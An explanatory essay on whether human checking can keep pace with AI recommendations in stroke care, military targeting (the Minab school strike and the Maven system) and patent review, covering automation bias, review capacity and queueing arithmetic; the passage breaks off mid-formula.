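# Can Human Deliberation Keep Pace with AI Recommendations in High-Stakes Decisions?

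## What does it mean to check an AI recommendation before acting on it?

Hospitals, armed forces, banks and security teams use AI systems that propose actions, such as transferring a patient, striking a building, freezing a payment or cutting a computer off from the network. A proposal is a recommendation when it goes to a person with the authority to accept or reject it. That person is supposed to be a safeguard, which only works if they can find a mistake in time to act on it. Software can produce recommendations in seconds or minutes. Whether people can examine them nearly that fast is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what checking involves.

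Stroke medicine is a useful first example because researchers have timed the steps. Some strokes happen when a clot blocks a large artery that feeds the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot through a catheter (thrombectomy), but the benefit shrinks with delay, and many smaller hospitals cannot perform the procedure. Someone has to decide quickly whether to send the patient to a hospital that can.

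*CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) followed this decision at two local hospitals in Catalonia, 30 to 60 minutes by road from the specialist centre. When a patient arrives, staff take a plain CT scan of the head. A cloud-based algorithm analyses the images and rates the probability of a blocked large artery as high or low. A stroke neurologist, working remotely, receives the rating and the images. The neurologist can also examine the patient by video and request a CT angiogram, a second scan that shows the vessels themselves. If the decision is then to transfer the patient, an ambulance is called.

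The study protocol encouraged neurologists to skip the angiogram when the algorithm gave a high probability and their own judgement agreed. This did not save the expected time before the ambulance call. The median time from arrival to transfer request was 59 minutes before neurologists received the algorithm's results and 61 minutes afterwards, with no clear difference after adjustment. Use of the angiogram at the local hospitals rose from 28% of patients to 81%. Part of that rise probably reflects better access to the scan, and the study compared two periods without randomising anyone. But Olive-Gadea and colleagues suggest that the neurologists preferred findings they could see for themselves. They could check an angiogram immediately, but a "high probability" result from a plain scan gave them nothing to verify on the spot.

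Results are better when the software works from the angiogram. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at four Houston hospitals that perform thrombectomy themselves. The software analysed the angiogram and sent an alert to the team's phones in under five minutes on average, and staff could open the images in the same application. The median time from the hospital door to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. The software accounts for fewer than five of those 88 minutes. Staff spend the rest bringing the patient to the scanner, looking at the images, agreeing on a plan and getting an anaesthetist, nurses and a surgical suite ready.

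The manufacturer's figures, listed by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, show an average alert time about 51 minutes shorter than usual care for this product. In the Houston trial, treatment started 11 minutes sooner after adjustment. The settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the time saved by the alert is evidently lost before treatment starts.

How much time AI saves depends on what was causing the delay. In *AI-based software to support mechanical thrombectomy transfer decision*, Koszarska, Kotlińska and colleagues studied five small Polish hospitals that had no means of sending images to a specialist elsewhere. The wait between angiogram and treatment decision took up nearly half of a median 104-minute stay, so there was plenty of time to save. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* reports that the time between scan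 and procedure fell from 47 minutes to 35 in a before-and-after comparison of 970 patients in western Sweden. By contrast, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* describes an alert for bleeding in the brain that did not improve radiologists' turnaround times.

### Predictions and recommendations

"This artery is blocked" is a prediction, which is true or false regardless of what anyone wants to do about it. "Send this patient for thrombectomy" is a recommendation, which also requires an aim, some estimate of the downsides, and a comparison with the alternatives. The same distinction applies to "this building is an arms depot" and "strike it". An officer could be right about the depot and wrong about the strike, because families live next door or because watching the building for another day would achieve more.

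Let *p* be the probability that the artery is blocked, *B* the benefit of transferring a patient who has a blockage, and *C* the harm of transferring one who doesn't. Transfer is worth it on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the neurologist should transfer at any probability above 10%. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. The scan helps estimate *p* but provides little information about *B* and *C*, which depend on the patient's general health and wishes, the length of the drive and who else needs the ambulance.

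A perfectly accurate prediction can support a bad recommendation. Outputs like "high" and "low" pose a less obvious problem, because somebody chose the cut-off between them. A clinician who treats "high" as an instruction to transfer the patient has adopted that person's view of how bad each kind of error would be, probably without knowing what that view was.

In the Catalan study, 66% of the transferred patients whom the algorithm rated high on the plain scan went on to have a thrombectomy, as did 29% of those it rated low. The 66% measures how often high-rated patients were treated, not how accurate the prediction was. Some of the high-rated patients who had no thrombectomy may have had no blockage, and others may have had one that doctors saw good reason not to remove. The right action can also change while the scan and the software stay the same. For example, the American Heart Association's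 *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (2026) broadened eligibility for thrombectomy.

### Verification, interrogation and deliberation

People use "checking" for at least three activities. Verification is testing whether a recommendation is right, using evidence other than the system's own assurance. Interrogation is asking the system about its evidence, its assumptions and the alternatives. Deliberation is weighing reasons, aims and alternatives before committing to an action.

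An on-call neurologist who receives a "high probability" flag from the software could open the angiogram, see the clot and order the transfer under a standing protocol. This would be verification alone, because nobody would have questioned the software or considered whether this particular patient stood to gain.

Suppose instead that the software can answer questions. The neurologist asks which part of the scan produced the flag, how sure the estimate is and what else could explain the pattern. The answers are sensible, so the neurologist orders the transfer without looking at the images. The neurologist has interrogated the recommendation but not verified it, because all the evidence came from the system being checked. Interrogation may well still expose a weak recommendation, since a vague or inconsistent answer is a warning.

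The neurologist might instead take the blockage as given and think hard about the rest. The patient is 91 and frail, the drive is 45 minutes, and the family has said the patient would not want aggressive treatment. This is serious deliberation, but it all depends on a blockage that no one has confirmed.

Each of these takes time, and the time available runs from the arrival of a recommendation to the last moment at which a decision still matters. That moment is clear for an incoming missile but less so for a stroke, because treatment loses value gradually. A neurologist who spends ten minutes on a check gives up a little of the benefit for a better chance of being right.

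Over-reliance is accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Both terms describe how a decision turned out, not how carefully someone made it. A doctor who accepts every flag without reading it over-relies only when the flag is wrong, which may be rare with a good system. That doctor's results could look the same as a careful colleague's for months.

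### Three arrangements of human control

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. How much opportunity a person has to do either depends on their position in relation to the action.

In the first arrangement, a human "in the loop" approves each action, as the neurologist does. In the second, the system acts by itself while a human "on the loop" supervises and can stop it, like an operator watching an automated chemical plant. In the third, the human is "out of the loop" and takes no part at the time of the action.

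In practice, the first two differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A patient stays where he is if the neurologist never answers, while a plant keeps running with a fault if the operator never looks up. Running out of time therefore leads to inaction under one arrangement and action under the other, and which is safer depends on the case.

Even the third arrangement involves people before and after the system acts. Engineers decide in advance when an automatic shutdown should fire, and others can study the record afterwards. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this slower work, such as noticing over many cases that a model's performance has drifted, from real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an error in one patient's report. The slower work protects future patients but comes too late to help the current one.

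The labels describe formal authority, which a person may not be able to use in practice. Someone who has to approve an action every two seconds is formally in the loop but has little time to check each one. Gaube and colleagues warn about designs that create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

### Where the worry comes from

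The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where machines had taken over routine control and people remained to deal with whatever went wrong. Bainbridge's central point was that this leaves people with the hardest part of the job while removing the practice that made them good at it. Skills fade without use, yet operators are likely to have to take over when conditions are abnormal and they need more skill than usual.

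Operators who only monitor an automated plant also know less about its current state. Operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time and, as Bainbridge put it, can act quickly only on minimum information. Telling people to watch more closely doesn't help. Vigilance experiments had already shown that even motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

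Bainbridge's argument about speed bears most directly on AI recommendations. She called it "an impossible task" for a person to check a computer that decides faster than they can, using more factors and more precise criteria. The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why human judgement should settle which results are acceptable.

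In the 1990s, researchers working with NASA ran experiments on a pattern of error they named automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced it to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". They distinguished two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

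*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Those students learned beforehand that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, and only one student followed none.

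The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it, so taking the aid away would have made things worse. They also underrated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. People who followed bad instructions did not, on the whole, think the machine was infallible. They had the correct reading in front of them, but they also had a joystick task competing for their attention.

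This fits a caution from Alberdi et al. (2009), who argue that the word "over-reliance" can suggest the wrong cause and therefore the wrong remedy, such as more training when training isn't the problem. It is safer to use the word for an outcome and leave the cause open. Students using a simulator also differ greatly from neurologists, and the Catalan doctors seem to have leaned the other way. Still, the concern has carried over to AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Experiments are needed to determine how much worse the bias gets when time is short.

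### Three demands

A useful check must meet three conditions. It must finish in the time available. It must be able to find a real error, and finding one must change the decision. It must also be independent of the system, because a system that has misread a scan is likely to misdescribe it too.

A check can fairly easily combine any two of these. Asking the software to explain itself is quick and the answer may be detailed, but all the evidence comes from the software. A glance from a second doctor is quick and independent, but will miss anything subtle. An angiogram is independent and can settle whether the artery is blocked, but it requires another scan when time is short.

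An extra check does not always delay treatment. In Catalonia, as local hospitals did more angiograms, the specialist centre repeated fewer scans, and the time from arrival to the start of thrombectomy fell by about 31 minutes. Olive-Gadea and colleagues think the earlier scans are the likely reason, though their study design cannot prove it. Running steps in parallel also saves time. The US medical regulator, the FDA, describes the software used in Houston as alerting a specialist while the first clinician carries out the standard review of the same images, so the human reading doesn't have to wait for the software's or depend on it.

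Neither remedy works in the case that worried Bainbridge, where the machine makes decisions too quickly, or uses too much information, for anyone to follow. Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. Where a person must check the details, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

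## What does the Minab school strike show about checking at speed?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The site had been a school for about a decade. The US military had prepared its target list with the help of an AI-enabled system, and a person had approved the site as a military target.

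The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it was responsible is strong. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the US at fault. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, linked the strike to a US attack in testimony to Congress. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the US in September.

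Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported at least 175 in early March and have also used 168. The Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* reports that the Minab prosecutor later listed 156, which ABC Color breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the full toll between 157 and 168. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the Airwars figures.

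### How a school stayed on the target list

The school's site was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that ran in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It describes a 2018 image with a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

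The military's records were out of date. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, and each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main database. A US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school and that the people developing targets never learned of it. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which may help explain why nobody revisited the entry.

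The Pentagon also keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, and the work of updating the list stopped. At Centcom, the team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Hegseth says the Pentagon also removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets. Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg that such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine.

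In the last days of February the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Planners fed the Minab site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data sources, and the US version runs partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Maven suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Much of that work now took several minutes, and the Minab site became a recommended target for the first day.

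Lawyers normally review a proposed target before a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. The Post's sources confirmed that the building was an approved target but could not say who approved it. They were also unsure what the planners thought was there. One said the military had identified the building as a factory, while another knew of an arms depot in the same area.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and teachers in Minab started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, but one father told the Post that he arrived at 11:20 and was waiting at the front door when the first missile hit. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawk missiles, but AP could not establish how many struck the school.

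### Eighty-six seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. People often quote this figure as if it were the time someone had to examine each target, and nobody could check a building's history that quickly.

But 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes. It depends on how many aircraft and missiles were available, and we can infer very little from it about how long anyone spent on a target beforehand. The US had been building its target list for decades, and many people can review different targets at the same time. Suppose 50 analysts divided 1,000 targets among themselves just before the war and each worked two twelve-hour days. They would have 1,200 hours in total, or 72 minutes per target, and the strikes could still land 86 seconds apart.

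The actual time spent on each target is unknown. The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, but the lists had thousands of entries, so that might mean an hour or a few hours for each. The effort was probably uneven. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been checked again.

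The average may be a better guide to the later weeks of the war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, an average of one every 200 seconds, which is slower than on the first day. By then, the military had presumably used up many of the targets it had prepared in peacetime, and analysts had to develop new ones during the war. When targets are developed this way, the pace of strikes depends more directly on the pace of checking.

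Maven's capacity has grown faster than this. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the system, says it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 5,000 a day, that is one potential target every 17 seconds. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This is one person's experience, and Manson does not place it in the Iran war, but it shows how approving each target can become a formality even when the rules require it.

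Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, thinks the time for review in such operations is too short. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to look through the intelligence and confirm that a target is legitimate. He may well be right, and the officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry also blame a compressed timetable. But nobody has published how long reviewers spent on Minab, and it cannot be worked out by dividing a day by 1,000.

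### Was the AI at fault?

Less than three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they reasoned that the Guard compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which analysts select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, while the military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets. In their account, human analysts either missed the public information about a school or failed to add it to the database, and they also missed the changes in the images.

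On this account, more AI might have saved the school. Software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and search far more documents than an analyst. The military already had image-comparison software, but according to Albergotti's sources, a comparison was usually requested only after a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly. A reviewer who saw nothing odd about the Minab site would have had no reason to request the comparison.

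In other early reporting, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The newspaper compared the strike to one in 1999, when US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data based partly on outdated maps. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the intelligence was indeed outdated, but that some Centcom personnel had also relied too much on the AI in Maven. Those personnel had expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about potential targets. According to the Los Angeles Times version of the story, it is not clear why they expected this.

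A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

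These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Semafor's sources mainly explained how a false entry got into the database and stayed there, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg explained why nobody caught it later. Analysts could have made the original mistake without AI, and their colleagues could then have missed it because they thought the software was checking for such mistakes. Palantir could also be right that Maven worked as the contract required, since staff who expect warnings the software was never built to give will assume that no warning means no error.

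If the officials are right, this was what Mosier, Skitka and colleagues call an omission error, and perhaps a particularly bad one, because the students in Skitka's experiment at least had an aid that usually announced events. Maven's measured accuracy at recognising objects in images would not settle the matter, since the school's military label came from a database.

Bloomberg's later account may deserve more weight because its sources took part in the investigation and spoke when it was nearly complete. Semafor's sources were partly describing normal practice, such as human reviewers looking over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and did not say that anyone had done this at Minab. However, Bloomberg's sources are anonymous and the evidence behind their judgement is secret. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether misplaced trust in the software was a major cause, or a minor one compared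 with a bad database and a rushed schedule.

### The missing check

A human decision did not protect the school. Cooper said in March that humans "will always make final decisions" on what to shoot, and no report has contradicted this. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews have traditionally been involved in approving a target. But if they all start from the same database entry, later approvals add little to the first. For example, a lawyer can correctly conclude that a Revolutionary Guard facility is a lawful target without learning that it is now a school.

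The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays parts of the Bloomberg story, reports that investigators found the people involved were highly confident in the military label. It also cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old in which no school was visible. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 commercial image that shows the play markings. The officials may have had an older or poorer image, or they may have looked at a good one and seen what the label led them to expect.

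Nobody seems to have checked the target against evidence from outside the targeting database. A recent satellite image would have helped, especially next to an old one. So would an internet search, since there was a fair amount of public information about a school on the site. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Either check would also have been independent of Maven, and could have shown that the label was wrong.

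A basic search for each target need not have taken long. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which twenty people could finish in a little over eight hours. Even a compressed timetable probably had room for that. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because we know which search would have worked. Many sites leave no trace online, names and addresses can be ambiguous, and a search for schools "near" a base would flag many sites that someone would then have to check. Bloomberg's reporters also say it is unclear whether a civilian-harm review, which would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, would have raised doubts about Minab. Still, a quick search was worth trying, given how little time it needed and how much was at stake.

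No enemy set the deadline, either. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from rushing to respond to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice (quoted in the Free Press Journal). Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. That is a real reason to strike many targets at once, but a weaker reason to strike all of them on the first day. Planners could have held back a site with an outdated file until somebody had looked at a new image.

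Speed and scale make an old kind of mistake more dangerous. Suppose that one entry in 500 is badly out of date. A campaign against 50 targets would probably avoid all the bad entries, but one against 13,000 would hit about 26 of them if nobody caught the errors. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He worries that AI that simply copies current military tasks will speed up that type of error.

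### What remains unpublished

As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its report on the Minab school strike. The inquiry began in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Hegseth has said the report will come out "when the appropriate time is right". By contrast, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

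The public therefore does not know who approved the target, whether anyone reviewed it in the final 48 hours, how long any review took, or what Maven displayed about the age of the intelligence. More time might have helped a reviewer who had only 30 seconds, but it would not have helped much if the reviewer had an hour and spent it rereading the database entry.

Without waiting for the Pentagon, the UN mission concluded that the US had not taken every feasible step to check whether the school was a military target, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, the Hindustan Times reports. Its findings are not binding.

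### Changes since the strike

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now re-review the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can obtain, and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new tool has already caught some anomalies.

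These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly. Staff had apparently expected Maven to check for stale data, and now it does. The open-source material matters most, because software that checks only the military's own files can find contradictions between them but not an error they all share.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags an old label, a person has to investigate and get the entry changed. Otherwise, the false label will still be there the next time someone draws up a list. Each flag also takes an analyst's time. The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams, and some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence could cause another such strike.

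The new flags could also make omission errors more likely. Before the strike, Maven did not look for inconsistencies, so the absence of a warning was no evidence that a target was sound. Now that it does, an analyst with a long list has a better reason to skip unflagged targets, including any that the software has wrongly passed. The risk depends on how many bad entries the tool misses, which can't be estimated from a few reported catches. Lewis argues that militaries can only find out whether their AI tools are making things better or worse by assessing the effects of their strikes afterwards.

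## How much checking can a team do, and what happens when it falls behind?

A team has a fixed number of hours for checking recommendations. If *V* recommendations arrive in a day and each needs *L* minutes of review, the team needs *V* × *L* minutes. This cannot exceed its review capacity *C*, the total time that qualified people can spend checking that day. Ten reviewers with six usable hours each have 3,600 minutes, enough to spend ten minutes on each of 360 recommendations or one minute on each of 3,600.

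*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) defines *L* as the time a reviewer needs to reach the depth the institution requires, because a manager could otherwise make the sum work on paper by cutting *L*. When the load exceeds capacity, reviewers skip some items or give each one less time than it needs, and they catch a smaller share of the errors.

An institution may not notice when its reviewers fall behind. Suppose 1,000 recommendations arrive each day, 2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones. They catch 16 errors and miss four. If volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still catch 16 errors a day, but now they miss 24. Anyone who counts only the errors caught will see no change.

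Software can do some of the checking, for example by re-running code. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) calls the share of output that software can check *m* and gives the total share checked as *m* + (1 − *m*) × *C*/(*V* × *L*), capped at 100%. If *m* is 20% and people have half the time they need for the rest, 60% of the output gets checked. If the volume then doubles, the figure drops to 40%. If software could check everything, the figure would be 100% at any volume, so the problem is worst where only a person can judge whether the output is right.

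### Volume and capacity

AI makes it easy to produce more output, and institutions that accept work from the public have already been affected. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

Naito argues that the review load can grow by a steady percentage each year, while hiring and training add roughly the same number of reviewers each year. If so, the load must eventually exceed what the reviewers can check. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays that point by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

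The weak point is the assumption about hiring. If capacity also grows by a percentage each year, load overtakes it only by growing faster. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has kept up surprisingly well. Its submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, according to Gan. The number of reviews rose 16-fold, and each paper has had about four reviews since 2021. From 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, so more submissions meant more reviewers.

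It is less clear that the reviews stayed as good. Their average length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, which is still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' confidence fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, with most of the drop occurring by 2023. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the 2026 reviews in full.

Naito's argument also applies only where outsiders can submit as much as they like. A hospital's caseload depends on how many people fall ill, so its staff may be able to keep up. A military chooses how many targets to strike, as the US did when it struck 1,000 on the first day of the Iran war. But even in these institutions, a task may cost less for a machine to do than for a person to verify. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) treats the two costs separately, and counts a task as verifiable only if an expert can establish the truth soon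 enough and at a price someone will pay.

A team's capacity to check can also shrink. Gan suggests that people learn to judge work partly by doing it, so a firm that automates junior work may run short of senior reviewers years later. Nobody has tested this prediction. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) reaches a related result with a mathematical model. Once an automated checker catches at least half of the errors, further improvements reduce the benefit of human skill, so an organisation that minimises its costs invests less in that skill. This saves money on average, but leaves the organisation worse at finding errors if the checker fails. Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants.

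### What patent examiners do with less time

The US Patent and Trademark Office provides unusually good evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, and the office sets how many hours they should spend on each application. Each promotion cuts those hours by about 10% to 15%. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14.

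*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) used these promotions to study the effect of review time. It followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications and compared each examiner's decisions at different grades. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners did not simply get easier cases.

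Examiners' grant rate rose after each promotion, by a total of 10 to 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, depending on how the analysis handled experience. Over the same range, their hours per application roughly halved. They also seem to have searched less, since they supplied a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited in the patents they granted. Rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, became a smaller share of all rejections.

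An overworked examiner who becomes more lenient is not necessarily making mistakes, because the examiner could have been too strict before. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at both offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. The average success rate was 44%. The foreign offices make mistakes too, but the result suggests that the additional patents were weaker than usual.

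Senior examiners' lighter supervision might explain some of the rise in grant rates, but rates also rose after earlier promotions that left formal supervision unchanged. Experience does not explain the rise either, because grant rates eventually fell as examiners spent longer at one grade, then jumped again when the next promotion cut their hours per application.

The errors leaned towards granting because the law requires examiners to grant a patent unless they can state a ground for rejection. Granting is therefore the default when time runs out. In other settings, time pressure could cause the opposite error. For example, a rushed neurologist might miss a patient who needed a transfer.

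These examiners had hours for each case and were checking human inventors' work, so the effect may not be the same size for a doctor with two minutes to check an AI recommendation. Still, extra checking time can pay for itself. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports a later estimate by Frakes and Wasserman that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

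The office has since reversed its approach. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, says the office now requires examiners to review more applications, has cut their training and has expanded its use of AI search tools. The backlog of unexamined applications fell from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. But applicants waited 11% longer on average for a final decision, and 7.6% of examiners were leaving each year, up from 2.9% in fiscal 2020.

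A case can also continue after the first review. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that requests to continue examining applications have risen sharply, partly because the US patent office has worked through more of its new applications.

### Why cases wait even when staff have time to spare

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses queueing theory to study work that comes back. A team with enough capacity on average can still have cases waiting, because cases arrive irregularly and some take much longer than others. Reviewers may have nothing to do for half an hour and then receive four cases at once, and they cannot use the idle time to check cases that have not yet arrived.

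Their model treats the team as a single server that takes cases in order. If cases arrive independently of each other, the average wait before a review starts is

*W* = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *T*.

*T* is the average staff time per case, including any later repair. *ρ* is the proportion of time the team is busy, or *T* divided by the average gap between arrivals. *c*² measures how much the time per case varies. It is the variance divided by the square of the mean (the squared coefficient of variation), so it is zero if every case takes equally long.

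The first factor grows quickly as the team nears full capacity. It is 1 when staff are busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The second factor makes the wait depend on variability as well as workload.

Suppose a case arrives every 12 minutes on average, and staff take an average of 10 minutes to handle each one by hand, with a *c*² of 0.25. The team then adopts an AI system whose output needs only a five-minute check, but 3% of cases turn out to be wrong and come back, each needing 100 minutes of repair. The average staff time per case is 5 + 0.03 × 100 = 8 minutes.

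With AI, 97% of cases take 5 minutes and 3% take 105, so the average time is 8 minutes. The average of the squared times is 0.97 × 25 + 0.03 × 11,025 = 355. Dividing this by 8² and subtracting 1 gives a *c*² of about 4.55.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff time per case (*T*) | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Proportion of time busy (*ρ*) | 83% | 67% |
| *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) | 5 | 2 |
| (1 + *c*²)/2 | 0.625 | 2.77 |
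| Average wait (*W*) | 31 minutes | 44 minutes |

The team does less work per case and is idle a third of the time, yet the average wait rises by 13 minutes. Almost all of the wait comes from the few cases that return. If none did, the average would be under two minutes. While the team works on one of these 105-minute jobs, about nine new cases arrive and have to wait.

The average also hides a change in waiting times. With AI, a third of cases start immediately, compared with a sixth by hand, but the rest wait an average of 67 minutes for a reviewer, up from about 38. If decisions must be made within an hour, the longer wait matters more than the time saved on a typical case.

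The result is sensitive to the error rate. If 2% of cases came back instead of 3%, the average wait with AI would be about 25 minutes, and AI would be faster than working by hand.

### How long to spend on each check

A longer check catches more errors, but each additional minute usually catches fewer than the last. Bartolucci and Vivo represent this with a curve:

*p*(*r*) = *f* + (*p*₀ − *f*) × e^(−*κr*).

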